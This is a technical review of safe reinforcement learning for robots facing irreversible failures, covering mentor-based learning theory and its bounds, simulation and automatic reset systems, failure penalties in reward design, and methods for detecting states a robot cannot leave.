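*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the learner can observe beforehand shows which is which.

A robot faces two unmarked switches. One turns on its charger, after which it earns a point per step, and the other cuts its power for good. Suppose its algorithm presses the left switch with probability p. Over T steps, it loses on average (1 − p)T points if the left switch is the charger and pT points if the right one is. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, whatever the value of p. Waiting doesn't help, because the robot earns nothing while it waits and can learn which switch is which only by pressing one, which may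 cut its power for good.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can have sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than time) in both. Theorists have avoided this result by adding assumptions, which Plaut and colleagues sort into groups. Here is what each would mean at the switches.

| Way out | Added assumption | The robot at the switches |
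|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Somebody restores the start after every attempt | Tries both and remembers |
| Communicating environment | Some policy leads back from every state | Can turn its own power back on |
| Judging the learner from where it is now | Earlier mistakes do not count | Is doing as well as possible without power |
| Prior knowledge | The learner knows the safety rule or a safe policy | Has the wiring diagram |
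| Outside help | A mentor knows an acceptable action | Asks |

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) adds another option by letting the learner abstain. Its cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret even though a single action can do arbitrarily large harm. The paper studies a bandit problem, where actions do not change the learner's situation, so abstaining never makes things worse later. A robot arm can often stop and wait safely too, but a drone in flight that is running low on battery cannot.

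### Why trying everything is fatal

A robot in a trap can still pass a standard that judges a learner only from where it is now. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this seemingly very lenient standard drives a learner into traps.

Write h_t for everything the agent has seen and done before step t. In an environment ν, let V*_ν(h_t) be the best value anyone could achieve from there, and V^π_ν(h_t) the value of the agent's own policy π, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

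V*_ν(h_t) − V^π_ν(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

A weaker version requires only the average gap to vanish.

The trouble is that asymptotic optimality must hold in "every environment". Suppose the agent gives up on some behaviour after n attempts, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Cohen and colleagues construct a second world that is identical to the real one, except that attempt n + 1 brings maximal reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both worlds. In the second, it falls short of the best value forever because it never makes the attempt that would reveal the difference. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every behaviour forever. The proof assumes that the real world offers no lasting near-maximal reward, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

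If one of those behaviours destroys the agent with probability at least ε per attempt, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance is at most about 0.7% after 500 attempts. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in that position must have lost most of its other options too. This term fits a robot stuck at the bottom of a crater, but is less apt for a robot bolted to a bench where nothing can break.

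The theorem sets no deadline, so it has little bearing on a robot that will run for ten years. Engineers also don't normally require optimality in every computable world. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether jumping from high enough up would let a person fly, never tested it, and was bothered that the question would stay open, whereas most people choose not to test it and don't regret that choice.

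A learner can decide for itself when to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes. With a discount of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and still gets 0, a further attempt is worth at most 0.46, so it stops. Stopping seems sensible, but it gives up any guarantee of finding the better action, and an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could still choose something fatal on its first attempt.

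### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Mentee, an agent proposed by Cohen and colleagues, leaves all exploration to a mentor. It holds beliefs about how the world works and about the mentor's policy, and it usually takes the action that looks best given those beliefs. When it has something to learn, it lets the mentor choose the action and observes the result.

Deciding when to hand over is the delicate part. For stretches of m steps under the mentor's control, Mentee calculates the expected information gain G_m, a measure of how much it expects its beliefs to change. Its probability of deferring is a weighted sum of terms

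min(1, η G_m / m),

where η is a constant set by the user and longer stretches carry less weight. The sum also includes stretches that began a few steps earlier, so that Mentee tends to see a lesson through. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. It can do better, because it is free to combine what it has seen in ways the mentor never tried.

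They tested Mentee on a simulated 10-by-10 grid with traps. An agent that fell into one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

Mentee has two limits that matter for robots. Only its exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still enter a trap by taking an action it wrongly rates as best. Its performance guarantee compares it with what the mentor could do from Mentee's current position, so the guarantee still holds after Mentee has entered a trap.

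### Guarantees for small worlds

Kosoy's guarantee counts the loss from an irreversible failure, such as a fall. The learner knows that one of N hypotheses is true, each specifying how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor must be "sane", which means that it never takes an action that loses long-run value, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. A sane advisor can therefore still be rather bad at the task.

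The learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis not yet discarded. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the learner lets the advisor act and watches. Over an effective horizon of T steps, the bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the bound on the number of delegations as T^(1/4). For a million steps, these terms are about 32,000 and 32. But both bounds also grow as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses they are at least a thousand times larger, and the regret bound exceeds the maximum possible loss of a million points.

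Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, use a different kind of help. Their learner asks for trial runs of a policy that it specifies, which for a robot would require an accurate simulator or an expendable copy of the robot. Regret then grows as √T, where T is time, with only about log T steps of trial runs. However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that both bounds weaken as the possible harm from an irreversible action increases, and in the worst case they grow in proportion to T.

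Both papers assume finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner with enough time could then ask about every state, whereas a real robot never sees exactly the same state twice.

### Infinitely many states and no resets

Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee without this restriction. Their learner starts with no data, is never reset and does not even observe its rewards. At any step it can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when each runs separately for T steps from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

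The learner can generalise because of an assumption called local generalization. States are points in a space of n dimensions. If π_m is the mentor's policy and P(s, a) the distribution of next states after action a in state s, then for any two states s and s′

‖P(s, π_m(s)) − P(s, π_m(s′))‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the most that the probability of any outcome can change if the robot copies what the mentor did in s′ instead of doing what the mentor would do in the current state. With L = 0.1 per centimetre, copying an action from a state one centimetre away raises the chance of losing the mug by at most 0.1.

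The proof consists of three reductions, each of which uses the solution of an easier problem to solve a harder one.

It begins with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step and tries to predict it. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class, standard algorithms make few mistakes, say at most R(k) in k steps. If the learner instead asks at random, on k of T steps on average, and learns only from those, the first reduction shows that it makes at most (T/k) R(k) mistakes on average. For example, a learner that makes at most five mistakes with constant feedback makes at most 50 on average if it asks on one step in ten.

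Each of 50 mistakes could break a mug, so the second reduction limits the harm a mistake can do. Before acting, the learner checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a state within distance ε of the current one. If so, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. By local generalization, each mistake then adds at most Lε to the chance of disaster. With L = 0.1 per centimetre and ε = 0.01 cm, 50 mistakes add at most 5 percentage points to the mentor's risk.

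A smaller ε means more questions. Each question about an unfamiliar state either corrects a mistake or adds an example that is more than ε away from all earlier examples of the same action. The space can hold only a limited number of such examples, but that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does with the planners' grids.

The third reduction extends the guarantee from avoiding disaster to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. A learner can lose reward by acting worse than the mentor would in the same state, or by ending up in worse states. Traps cause the second kind of loss. Because the learner never sees rewards, it behaves the same way whatever counts as a disaster, and the guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore define disaster afterwards as missing some set of states that the mentor would have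 reached. If the added chance of this is at most r over a run of T steps, the learner loses at most rT in reward from being in worse states.

With suitable choices of ε and k, both quantities are sublinear:

regret = O( L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ) )

questions = O( T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d + 1/σ + E[D^n]) ).

Here d measures the complexity of the policy class, D is the diameter of the region the learner visits, and σ measures how widely the next state is spread. O(·) omits constant factors. As T grows, the learner's average loss per step and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero.

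The assumptions are hard to drop. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm either asks the mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a disaster in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one. They also show that avoiding disaster is impossible without local generalization.

### How long would a robot have to ask?

The exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) is close to 1 unless n is small. The table shows the term T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) alone, leaving out all the other factors.

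| Dimensions, n | Term at a million steps | Steps until it falls to 10% of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 178,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² |
| 14 | 631,000 | 10³⁰ |

The positions and speeds of a seven-jointed arm already make 14 dimensions. At n = 10, the learner may have to ask for help on more than half of its first million steps. The regret bound is worse, because log T is about 14 after a million steps. Even with L = d = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. A robot might do much better than these upper bounds, but its safety would not follow from the theorem.

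The term 1/σ is also a problem for robots, because it is large when their surroundings change little from one step to the next. If a mug on a one-metre table moves at most a centimetre per step, its next position lies within a two-centimetre strip, so 1/σ is at least 50 relative to a uniform distribution over the table. With ten quantities that change this slowly, it is about 10¹⁷. Another version of the theorem avoids this term but limits the class of policies more strictly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that this limit excludes even the class of simple thresholds, such as "stop pushing when the mug is within x centimetres of the edge".

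Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm is not ready for practical use and that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions. They reply that the exponent in the bounds comes from having to ask questions across the whole space. An earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite environments in which every error is recoverable, has the same exponent, so irreversibility is not the cause of the slow learning. They also suggest starting the robot with a set of recorded examples so that it needs to ask about less of the space. This reply is more useful for robotics, where a few dozen demonstrations are common. But it again relies on prior knowledge, and nobody has yet proved how much it improves the bounds.

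### Would the robot know when to ask?

The algorithm has to measure how far the present state is from earlier ones, using an encoding in which local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as a plain number breaks this assumption because it puts 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together. A better encoding would place them far apart. The edge of a table poses the same problem here as it did for the planning methods that assume safety changes smoothly between states.

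They reply that the learner needs to know only the distance to the nearest relevant example, not the encoding itself or L. That requirement is weaker in theory, but a robot that could compute those distances would already know a good deal about where the dangers are. They acknowledge that the requirement amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

An experiment in a video game shows how such detection can fail. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent with PPO to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. They then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help whenever it was unsure. Across 1,000 levels, asking improved the results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had jumped over the coin. A detector of unusual observations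 worked better than the agent's own uncertainty, but no better than asking at random moments.

Trinh and colleagues found a likely reason. For comparison, they trained two helpers on the changed game to decide when to call the expert. The helper given the screen image called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal features called less often with the coin in view than without it. Apparently the agent had never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough. A robot that has always worked in the middle of the table may have no internal feature for the edge.

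This result comes from one game and one training algorithm, so large pre-trained vision models may do better. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for comparing methods across more varied environments. The agents train without the expert, then must decide when to hand over control in situations that differ from training.

### Who answers?

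The guarantees are limited by the mentor's own competence. If the mentor drops one mug in a hundred, a robot that does nearly as well will still drop mugs. Cohen and colleagues suggest choosing the mentor by the failure one fears most, such as a surgeon for surgery. They also consider letting the mentor veto dangerous actions, and agree that this is better if the mentor can recognise them. However, judging an action requires more insight than demonstrating one. In complex surroundings, a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, and be unable to recognise the danger when a robot proposes it.

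In the theory, the mentor must also answer before the robot acts, whereas a robot requests a reset after it is stuck. A robot arm can pause above a mug to wait for an answer, but nobody can advise a race car 60 times a second. If each answer took five seconds, 534,000 questions would take about 740 hours. Cohen and colleagues allow the mentor to be another program if people already trust it to be safe. For a fast robot, such a mentor is much like a backup controller, which somebody has to build and test first.

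Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, tried to automate much of the mentor's work. They started from HiL-SERL, a method in which a person watches a robot arm learn and takes over with a hand-held controller when it gets nowhere. Their system learns to take over by itself. It estimates the robot's progress V_t on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares each recent change ΔV with an expected rate c:

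R_t = (1 − V_t) Σ_i γ_r^i (c − ΔV_{t−i}).

The factor γ_r, which is below 1, gives older steps less weight. If the arm should gain 0.02 per step but has been stuck at 0.3 for ten steps, R_t is 0.14 before this weighting. When the score stays high enough, the system looks up a similar situation from past interventions and steers towards a promising state that the robot reached afterwards.

On five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. The reduction in human work is convincing because it appeared in every task, but the higher success rate reflects only seven more successes in 100 attempts and could be chance.

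UniIntervene can reduce a mentor's workload, but it doesn't provide the knowledge that Heaven or Hell requires. It triggers when progress stalls, regardless of danger, so an arm that pushes a mug smoothly towards a target beside the edge may seem to be doing well until the mug falls. Its advice also comes from earlier attempts, which would not help with a switch that nobody has tried. Deng and colleagues say that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, which are the cases where, on this view, a learner needs a mentor.

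People can also make a learner's surroundings safer in advance, so that it has far fewer questions to ask. Cohen and colleagues compare this with bringing up children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic for years, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

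## The view that failures should be allowed where they can be repaired

On this view, engineers should treat a robot much as those parents treat a child, letting it fail and focusing on providing places where failure does little harm. Such a place can be a simulator, where a reset restores everything at once, or a real workstation where a machine catches the robot or puts the objects back.

### A permanent loss becomes a price

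Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. On average, the direct route earns 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, and the safe route earns 80.

If nobody can repair the robot, taking the direct route will almost surely end its income eventually. On average, the robot completes 99 deliveries and earns 8,910 points before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. The direct route has the higher expected total only if the robot will make at most 22 trips.

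Baumann and colleagues leave the robot destroyed. Suppose, going beyond their example, that a workshop can rebuild it for c points and without any loss of time. The direct route then earns

0.99 × 90 − 0.01c = 89.1 − 0.01c

points a trip, which is more than 80 whenever c is below 910. The owner can pay the equivalent of eleven safe deliveries for each rebuild and still come out ahead.

Time matters too. If the robot sets off again as soon as it has delivered, the owner should compare points per step. The safe route earns 80/20 = 4 points per step. If a rebuild is free but takes D steps, the direct route earns 89.1/(10 + 0.01D) points per step, which is more than the safe route earns until D reaches about 1,200.

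Repairing a robot after a failure does not make people nearby any safer, but it means the damage is not permanent, so the owner can weigh the cost of repair against the time saved by allowing failures.

### Failing in simulation

A failure in simulation has almost no consequences. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, forecasts that simulated reinforcement learning will prevail in robotics, as reinforcement learning did for language models. Those models first learned by imitating text, which left them with habits such as confidently making up answers. Vedder credits reinforcement learning with removing most of these habits, because it scores a whole attempt by its outcome. Robot models still learn by imitation and are still unreliable. People can correct a robot's mistakes and train it on the corrections, but Vedder considers doing this for every new task untenable.

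The comparison with language models also shows how much depends on resets. A language model that practises mathematics starts from a prompt and perhaps a textbook on disk. A computer can restore both exactly, as often as necessary, and a wrong answer breaks nothing. A robot gets such conditions only in a simulator. Vedder is highly confident that the winning approach will be to rebuild a real scene in a traditional simulator, train the robot there and return it to the real scene. World Labs, a company that builds such simulations, argues for them in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) on the similar grounds that failures on hardware are slow to find and expensive to recover from.

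A simulator can also start an attempt anywhere, for instance with a peg already halfway into its hole. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) build on varied resets of this kind in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. They describe current simulated training as brittle and specific to one task, because engineers must design the rewards and the order of practice for each task.

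The best evidence for simulation comes from walking. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the startup Figure collected years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that the resulting model walked on a real robot without changes. Lee adds that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), Nikita Rudin, the head of Flexion Robotics, says that even locomotion is far from solved and that camera input makes the transfer from simulation to a real robot much harder.

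In an experiment in *ENPIRE*, three coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) had to write a controller that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed with a real block, where friction and contact varied from trial to trial.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two reinforcement learning researchers give a general reason to expect such gaps: the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a robot has to keep learning after it leaves one. The gaps are a particular problem for irreversible failures, since a simulator contains only the traps its builders put in. If the gears of a simulated arm cannot strip, the arm may learn a jerky movement that strips them in reality. Engineers can then add that failure to the simulator, but only after a real arm has broken.

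### Machines that restore the scene

Researchers have also made it easier for real robots to recover from failures. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, hang a small humanoid from a robot arm that catches it when it falls and sets it upright. In *ENPIRE*, coding agents write the programs that reset a workstation. Fang and colleagues avoid most resets by choosing a task that the robot can do from the current scene. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, guide a stuck arm back along a path that a person demonstrated once.

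| System | Tasks | Practice on real robots | Result | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Walking on a treadmill; swinging from ropes | 20 minutes; 15 minutes | Walking speed doubled; learned to swing from scratch | Designing the training schedule for each task |
| *ENPIRE* | Pushing a block; inserting pins; inserting a graphics card; cutting a zip tie | With eight robots, 40 minutes for the pins and 2 hours for the block | 99% on all but the graphics card, with up to eight retries | Recording examples and checking the reset programs before training |
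| Fang and colleagues | Eight table-top tasks in four reversible pairs | 6 hours in one typical run | Success rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs | 30 scene recoveries in the 6 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | Two insertions, three objects to hang up, one drawer | 8 to 45 minutes per task | 50 successes in 50 attempts on every task | Marking attempts as successes or failures |

Hu and colleagues attached the humanoid's shoulders to the arm with four elastic ropes and a force sensor. If the robot's torso tips too far or the ropes pull hard to one side, training pauses and the arm lifts the robot back into position. The arm also follows the robot's sideways movements. When they held the arm still instead, it often dragged the robot backwards and slowed its learning. The humanoid had already learned to walk in simulation, but its speed doubled in 20 minutes, which suggests that it still had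 a good deal to learn after simulation.

The arm can carry only 5 kg, so this set-up could not catch a full-size humanoid. Hu and colleagues propose an industrial arm or an overhead crane for that. Their robot's falls did little damage partly because it was only 56 cm tall and weighed 3.4 kg, a size they chose so that it could practise unattended without harming itself or its surroundings.

The reset programs in *ENPIRE* can be long. For the graphics card, the program finds the motherboard and the slot in the camera images, grips the card, checks the grip using the motor's torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. If a step fails, the program can detect the failure and try again. People supply a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and assess the agents' programs before training begins. The programs need no further human work during training, and all eight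 robots can share them.

The 99% success rate counts an attempt as successful if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only about four times in ten would reach 99%. They are not independent, because the robot sees how the last try went. Recovering from a failed try is a useful skill, but a buyer can learn little from the figure about how often the first try works.

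In Fang and colleagues' six-hour run, the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In separate tests, the vision-language model that supervised practice correctly identified the feasible tasks in 96 of 100 scenes and judged success correctly in all 100 pairs of before-and-after images. The arm needed help mainly when a failure left objects in positions that its training data barely covered.

Liu and colleagues use simple geometric rules instead of a learned reset policy. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from a moving section of the demonstrated path, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm, unless that would move it backwards along the path. If the gripper makes less than 5 mm of progress in 20 steps near the target object, the arm backs off to a safe point and replays the demonstrated approach. Without these rules, the same learning algorithm succeeded at most 20 times in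 50 after the same amount of practice and never succeeded on four of the six tasks, even though it had 20 demonstrations instead of one.

The two rules depend on each other. On the insertion tasks, the arm did worse with only the first rule than with no guidance at all, because the path led it to places where it easily got stuck and nothing got it out. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a single path cannot deal with widely varying failures. All their tasks begin with the object already in the robot's hand, so replaying the approach would not help if a plug had slipped out and rolled away.

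### What a failure should be worth to the learner

The consequences of a failure can affect what a robot learns only if the training signal includes them. This is easy to get wrong when an episode ends.

Most algorithms estimate the value of a state by adding the next reward to the discounted value of the state that follows. If a fall ends the episode, no state follows, and by convention the learner counts everything after the fall as 0. Suppose a walking robot receives −1 per step until it reaches a target, to make it hurry. With a discount of 0.99, staying on its feet forever without reaching the target is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, while a terminated episode is worth 0, so the robot learns to fall. It would do so even if it had learned to reach the target in 50 steps, because those steps are worth about −39.5 and an immediate fall is worth 0.

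The repair is to value failure below every alternative. If a fall brings a final reward F, a robot that falls after k steps receives a discounted total of

−100 + 0.99^k (F + 100).

When F is above −100, this total is highest at k = 0, so the robot falls at once. When F is below −100, the total rises as k grows but never reaches −100, so staying up is always better. In general, failure has to be worth less than r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward for a single step. For this robot, the threshold drops from −100 at γ = 0.99 to −1,000 at γ = 0.999, so with a penalty of −150 it would learn to stay upright at the first discount but to fall at the second.

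An enormous penalty can instead stop the robot from trying at all. Suppose the robot risks an immediate fall if it sets off for the target, but can stand still forever for a return of −100. With F = −150, setting off is worthwhile as long as the chance of a fall is below 55%. With F = −10,000, the chance has to be below 0.6%, so an untrained robot would never take a step. The penalty works like the cost c of rebuilding the delivery robot, and ideally it should reflect how bad a fall actually is.

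Designers can avoid negative rewards. Hu and colleagues' walking robot receives exp(−100 (v − v_target)²) at each step, where v is its speed in metres per second. The reward is always positive. It is 1 at the target speed and 0.37 at 0.1 m/s above or below it. Each step the robot stays upright adds to its total, so a fall, which earns 0, is the worst outcome even without a penalty. But positive step rewards are a poor choice for tasks that end on success, because the robot can earn more by delaying the finish.

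Liu and colleagues reward only success, which gives the robot no reason to fall or dawdle. However, a crash and a harmless failure then both earn 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer the harmless failure, except that a crash may prevent it from succeeding later in the same episode.

The learner also has to treat a time limit differently from a failure. If training stops an attempt after 300 steps while the robot is still walking well, the learner should use its estimate of the reward that would have followed instead of 0. If it treats a reset after a fall as an ordinary move back to the start, falling gives a robot that has wandered far away an easy way to return.

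### Damage that no reset repairs

The calculation works only if somebody can repair the failure. Suppose the 1% risk on the direct route were that the delivery robot would knock somebody over. A workshop can rebuild a robot for c points, but no payment can return an injured person to their state before the accident, and that person never agreed to the trade.

The designer could still set c at a million points, and the robot would then choose the safe route by a wide margin. But it would first need an estimate of the risk, and a robot that learns only from experience would get that estimate by hitting people. It could learn in simulation instead, if the simulated crowd moves like a real one. Safety would then depend on the simulator's accuracy, just as a safety filter depends on the accuracy of the robot's model.

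Broken hardware is less serious but common. The four systems in the table move robots and objects back into place, but none replaces a part. *ENPIRE* relies on preventing damage by limiting each gripper's force, so that a misaligned card makes the gripper stall instead of pushing until something breaks. A robot that leaves its permitted region fails the attempt and triggers a reset. These safety constraints are simpler than the boundaries in control engineering, but engineers worked them out in advance in much the same way. Resets also don't undo wear. Hu and colleagues' humanoid can run for more than an hour without its motors overheating, but each fall still strains the same joints.

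Defenders of the view can concede all this, because they recommend allowing failure only where it can be repaired. Repair is possible in simulators and at fenced-off workstations with light or force-limited robots, where most robot learning today takes place. The view gives little guidance for a heavy robot that has to learn among people.

### When the resets stop

A robot usually loses its resets when it leaves the place where it trained. Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulator that restores it after every trip, and each trip is a separate episode. It will learn to take the direct route, which is worth 89 points, over the safe route, which is worth 80. If it keeps taking the direct route in a real city, where nothing restores it, it will last about 100 trips. To prefer the safe route, it has to learn that destruction also ends all later deliveries, and it has to give those deliveries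 enough weight, which here requires a discount factor above about 0.92 per delivery.

Physical support has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues trained one version of their humanoid with the supporting arm held high throughout. Its reward rose very quickly because it leaned on the ropes, but collapsed when they lowered the arm by 2 cm for the test. In Liu and colleagues' drawer task, a robot arm that received guidance throughout training improved for about 19,500 steps and then got worse, partly because it had come to rely on the corrections.

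Both groups solved this by withdrawing the help during training. Hu and colleagues lowered the arm by 2 cm over 50,000 steps. The humanoid trained this way later put about 1 N of vertical force on the arm, or 3% of its weight, compared with 2.4 N for the one trained with the arm held high. Starting with the arm low worked less well, because the robot fell too often at first to collect useful data. Liu and colleagues switched the guidance off permanently once the robot completed an episode with fewer than ten corrections.

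Gradually withdrawing support teaches a robot to manage without it, but not how to recover from a failure. The humanoid never practised getting up, because the arm always did this for it. To work alone, it needs a separate recovery skill.

The owner could instead keep the repair service running after training. *From Generalists to Specialists*, a blog post from the University of Southern California, argues that robots should go on improving during deployment, but that human resets cannot keep pace with the variety of real environments. Whether this is practical depends largely on who owns the robots. A company with 100 delivery robots, each making ten direct trips a day, would lose about ten robots a day. It could keep a workshop busy rebuilding them for less than 910 points each, whereas a household with one robot has no workshop.

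## Can a robot recognise a state it cannot leave?

A company can send somebody to rescue a stuck robot only if the company knows the robot is stuck. The other approaches also depend on recognising such states, and most require it earlier. An early abort has to happen while the mug is still on the table. A planner that must preserve a way home has to identify the moves that would cut it off. A learned recovery policy does not account for a lost mug unless somebody has labelled the loss a violation. In mentor theory, the learner that Plaut and colleagues describe avoids this problem by asking for help in unfamiliar states, but it therefore asks even when those states are safe.

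### Before and after the fall

Suppose the arm is about to push the mug along the edge of the table. To predict the trap, it has to judge from the present scene that this push may lose the mug for good. Detecting the trap afterwards only requires it to notice that nothing it does brings the mug back from the floor. Detection comes too late to save the mug, but it spares a person from watching the robot all day and stops the robot from reaching for hours at something it cannot get.

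Detection has to be very accurate to be useful. If a robot gets stuck once in 25,000 steps and its detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 steps, a person makes 25 needless visits for every necessary one. If the detector misses a trap, all the robot's practice is wasted until someone checks on it.

Engineers can often write a detector by hand, such as the scripted checks in the CRONOS benchmark. A rule like "the mug is lower than the table top" works well, but only for traps they have foreseen. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that judging reversibility in general requires a working knowledge of physics, which a standard reinforcement learner lacks. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of irreversibility in the robot's own experience.

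### Which came first?

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found such a signal in the order of events. In recordings of the arm at work, the mug moves from the centre to the edge about as often as it moves back. It often falls from the edge to the floor but never returns. Their method trains a network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the network gives both orders similar probabilities, the robot can probably get from either state to the other. If it gives one order a much higher probability, an irreversible step probably lies between them. The recording shows the true order, so nobody has to label anything.

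The method scores an action by estimating how likely the robot's present observation is to come after the action's outcome rather than before it. The score is about 0.5 for a move the robot makes equally often in both directions, and 0 for one it never undoes. A sideways push that leaves the mug on the edge half the time and knocks it off half the time scores about 0.25. Reversibility-Aware Exploration penalises actions with low scores. A second version, for control, blocks them, so it works like a learned safety filter.

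Grinsztajn and colleagues ran their tests on a pole-balancing task, a small grid world called Turf, and the puzzle Sokoban, but not on a robot. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. In the simpler tasks, the researchers obtained policies that never failed, even without giving the agent a reward.

The signal depends on how the robot behaves as well as on what is possible, which is a weakness in robotics. Suppose an arm has learned to push a mug from left to right, and a person puts it back on the left after each attempt. Every recording then shows the mug on the left first, so the network will score a push to the right as irreversible, although the arm could easily push the mug back. The scores are reliable only if the robot's behaviour stays varied, and it usually becomes less varied as the robot gets better at its task.

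### Counting returns

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replaced the network with a running count. After the agent takes action a in state s, their algorithm waits to see whether s comes up again within K steps. It sets y to 1 if so and to 0 if not, and updates an average:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + α y.

With enough visits, Φ approaches the probability of returning within K steps. The agent loses λ(1 − Φ) points of reward for each action. If λ = 0.6, it loses 0.6 points for a move that it never undoes within K steps.

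Whether a move looks reversible depends heavily on K, the number of steps allowed for a return. Under the mug's original policy, a mug at the edge returns to the centre within one step with probability 0.6, within two steps with probability 0.78, and eventually with probability 0.86. For an arm that needs 200 steps to fetch a cube from a far corner, K = 2 would make every trip there look irreversible.

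The method also includes a rollback. If an action turns out at least three times as bad as the agent expected, the simulator puts the agent back in the state it just left. Sorstkins and colleagues tested this on cliff walking, a standard toy problem in which an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the starting square. Falls dropped by more than 99.8%, from 2.21 per episode to 0.0037.

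However, the agent had not learned to recognise the cliff. When Sorstkins and colleagues tested the parts separately, rollback alone produced the whole improvement. With the reversibility estimate alone, the agent fell 2.38 times per episode, slightly more often than an ordinary learner, which fell 2.21 times. With rollback alone, it needed 2.4 rollbacks per episode, close to the ordinary learner's number of falls. In a second task, with a simulated taxi, the agent with rollback alone needed 110.3 rollbacks, where the ordinary learner made 110.2 illegal moves. Apparently the agent kept making the same mistakes at about the same rate, and the simulator undid them before they were counted as failures.

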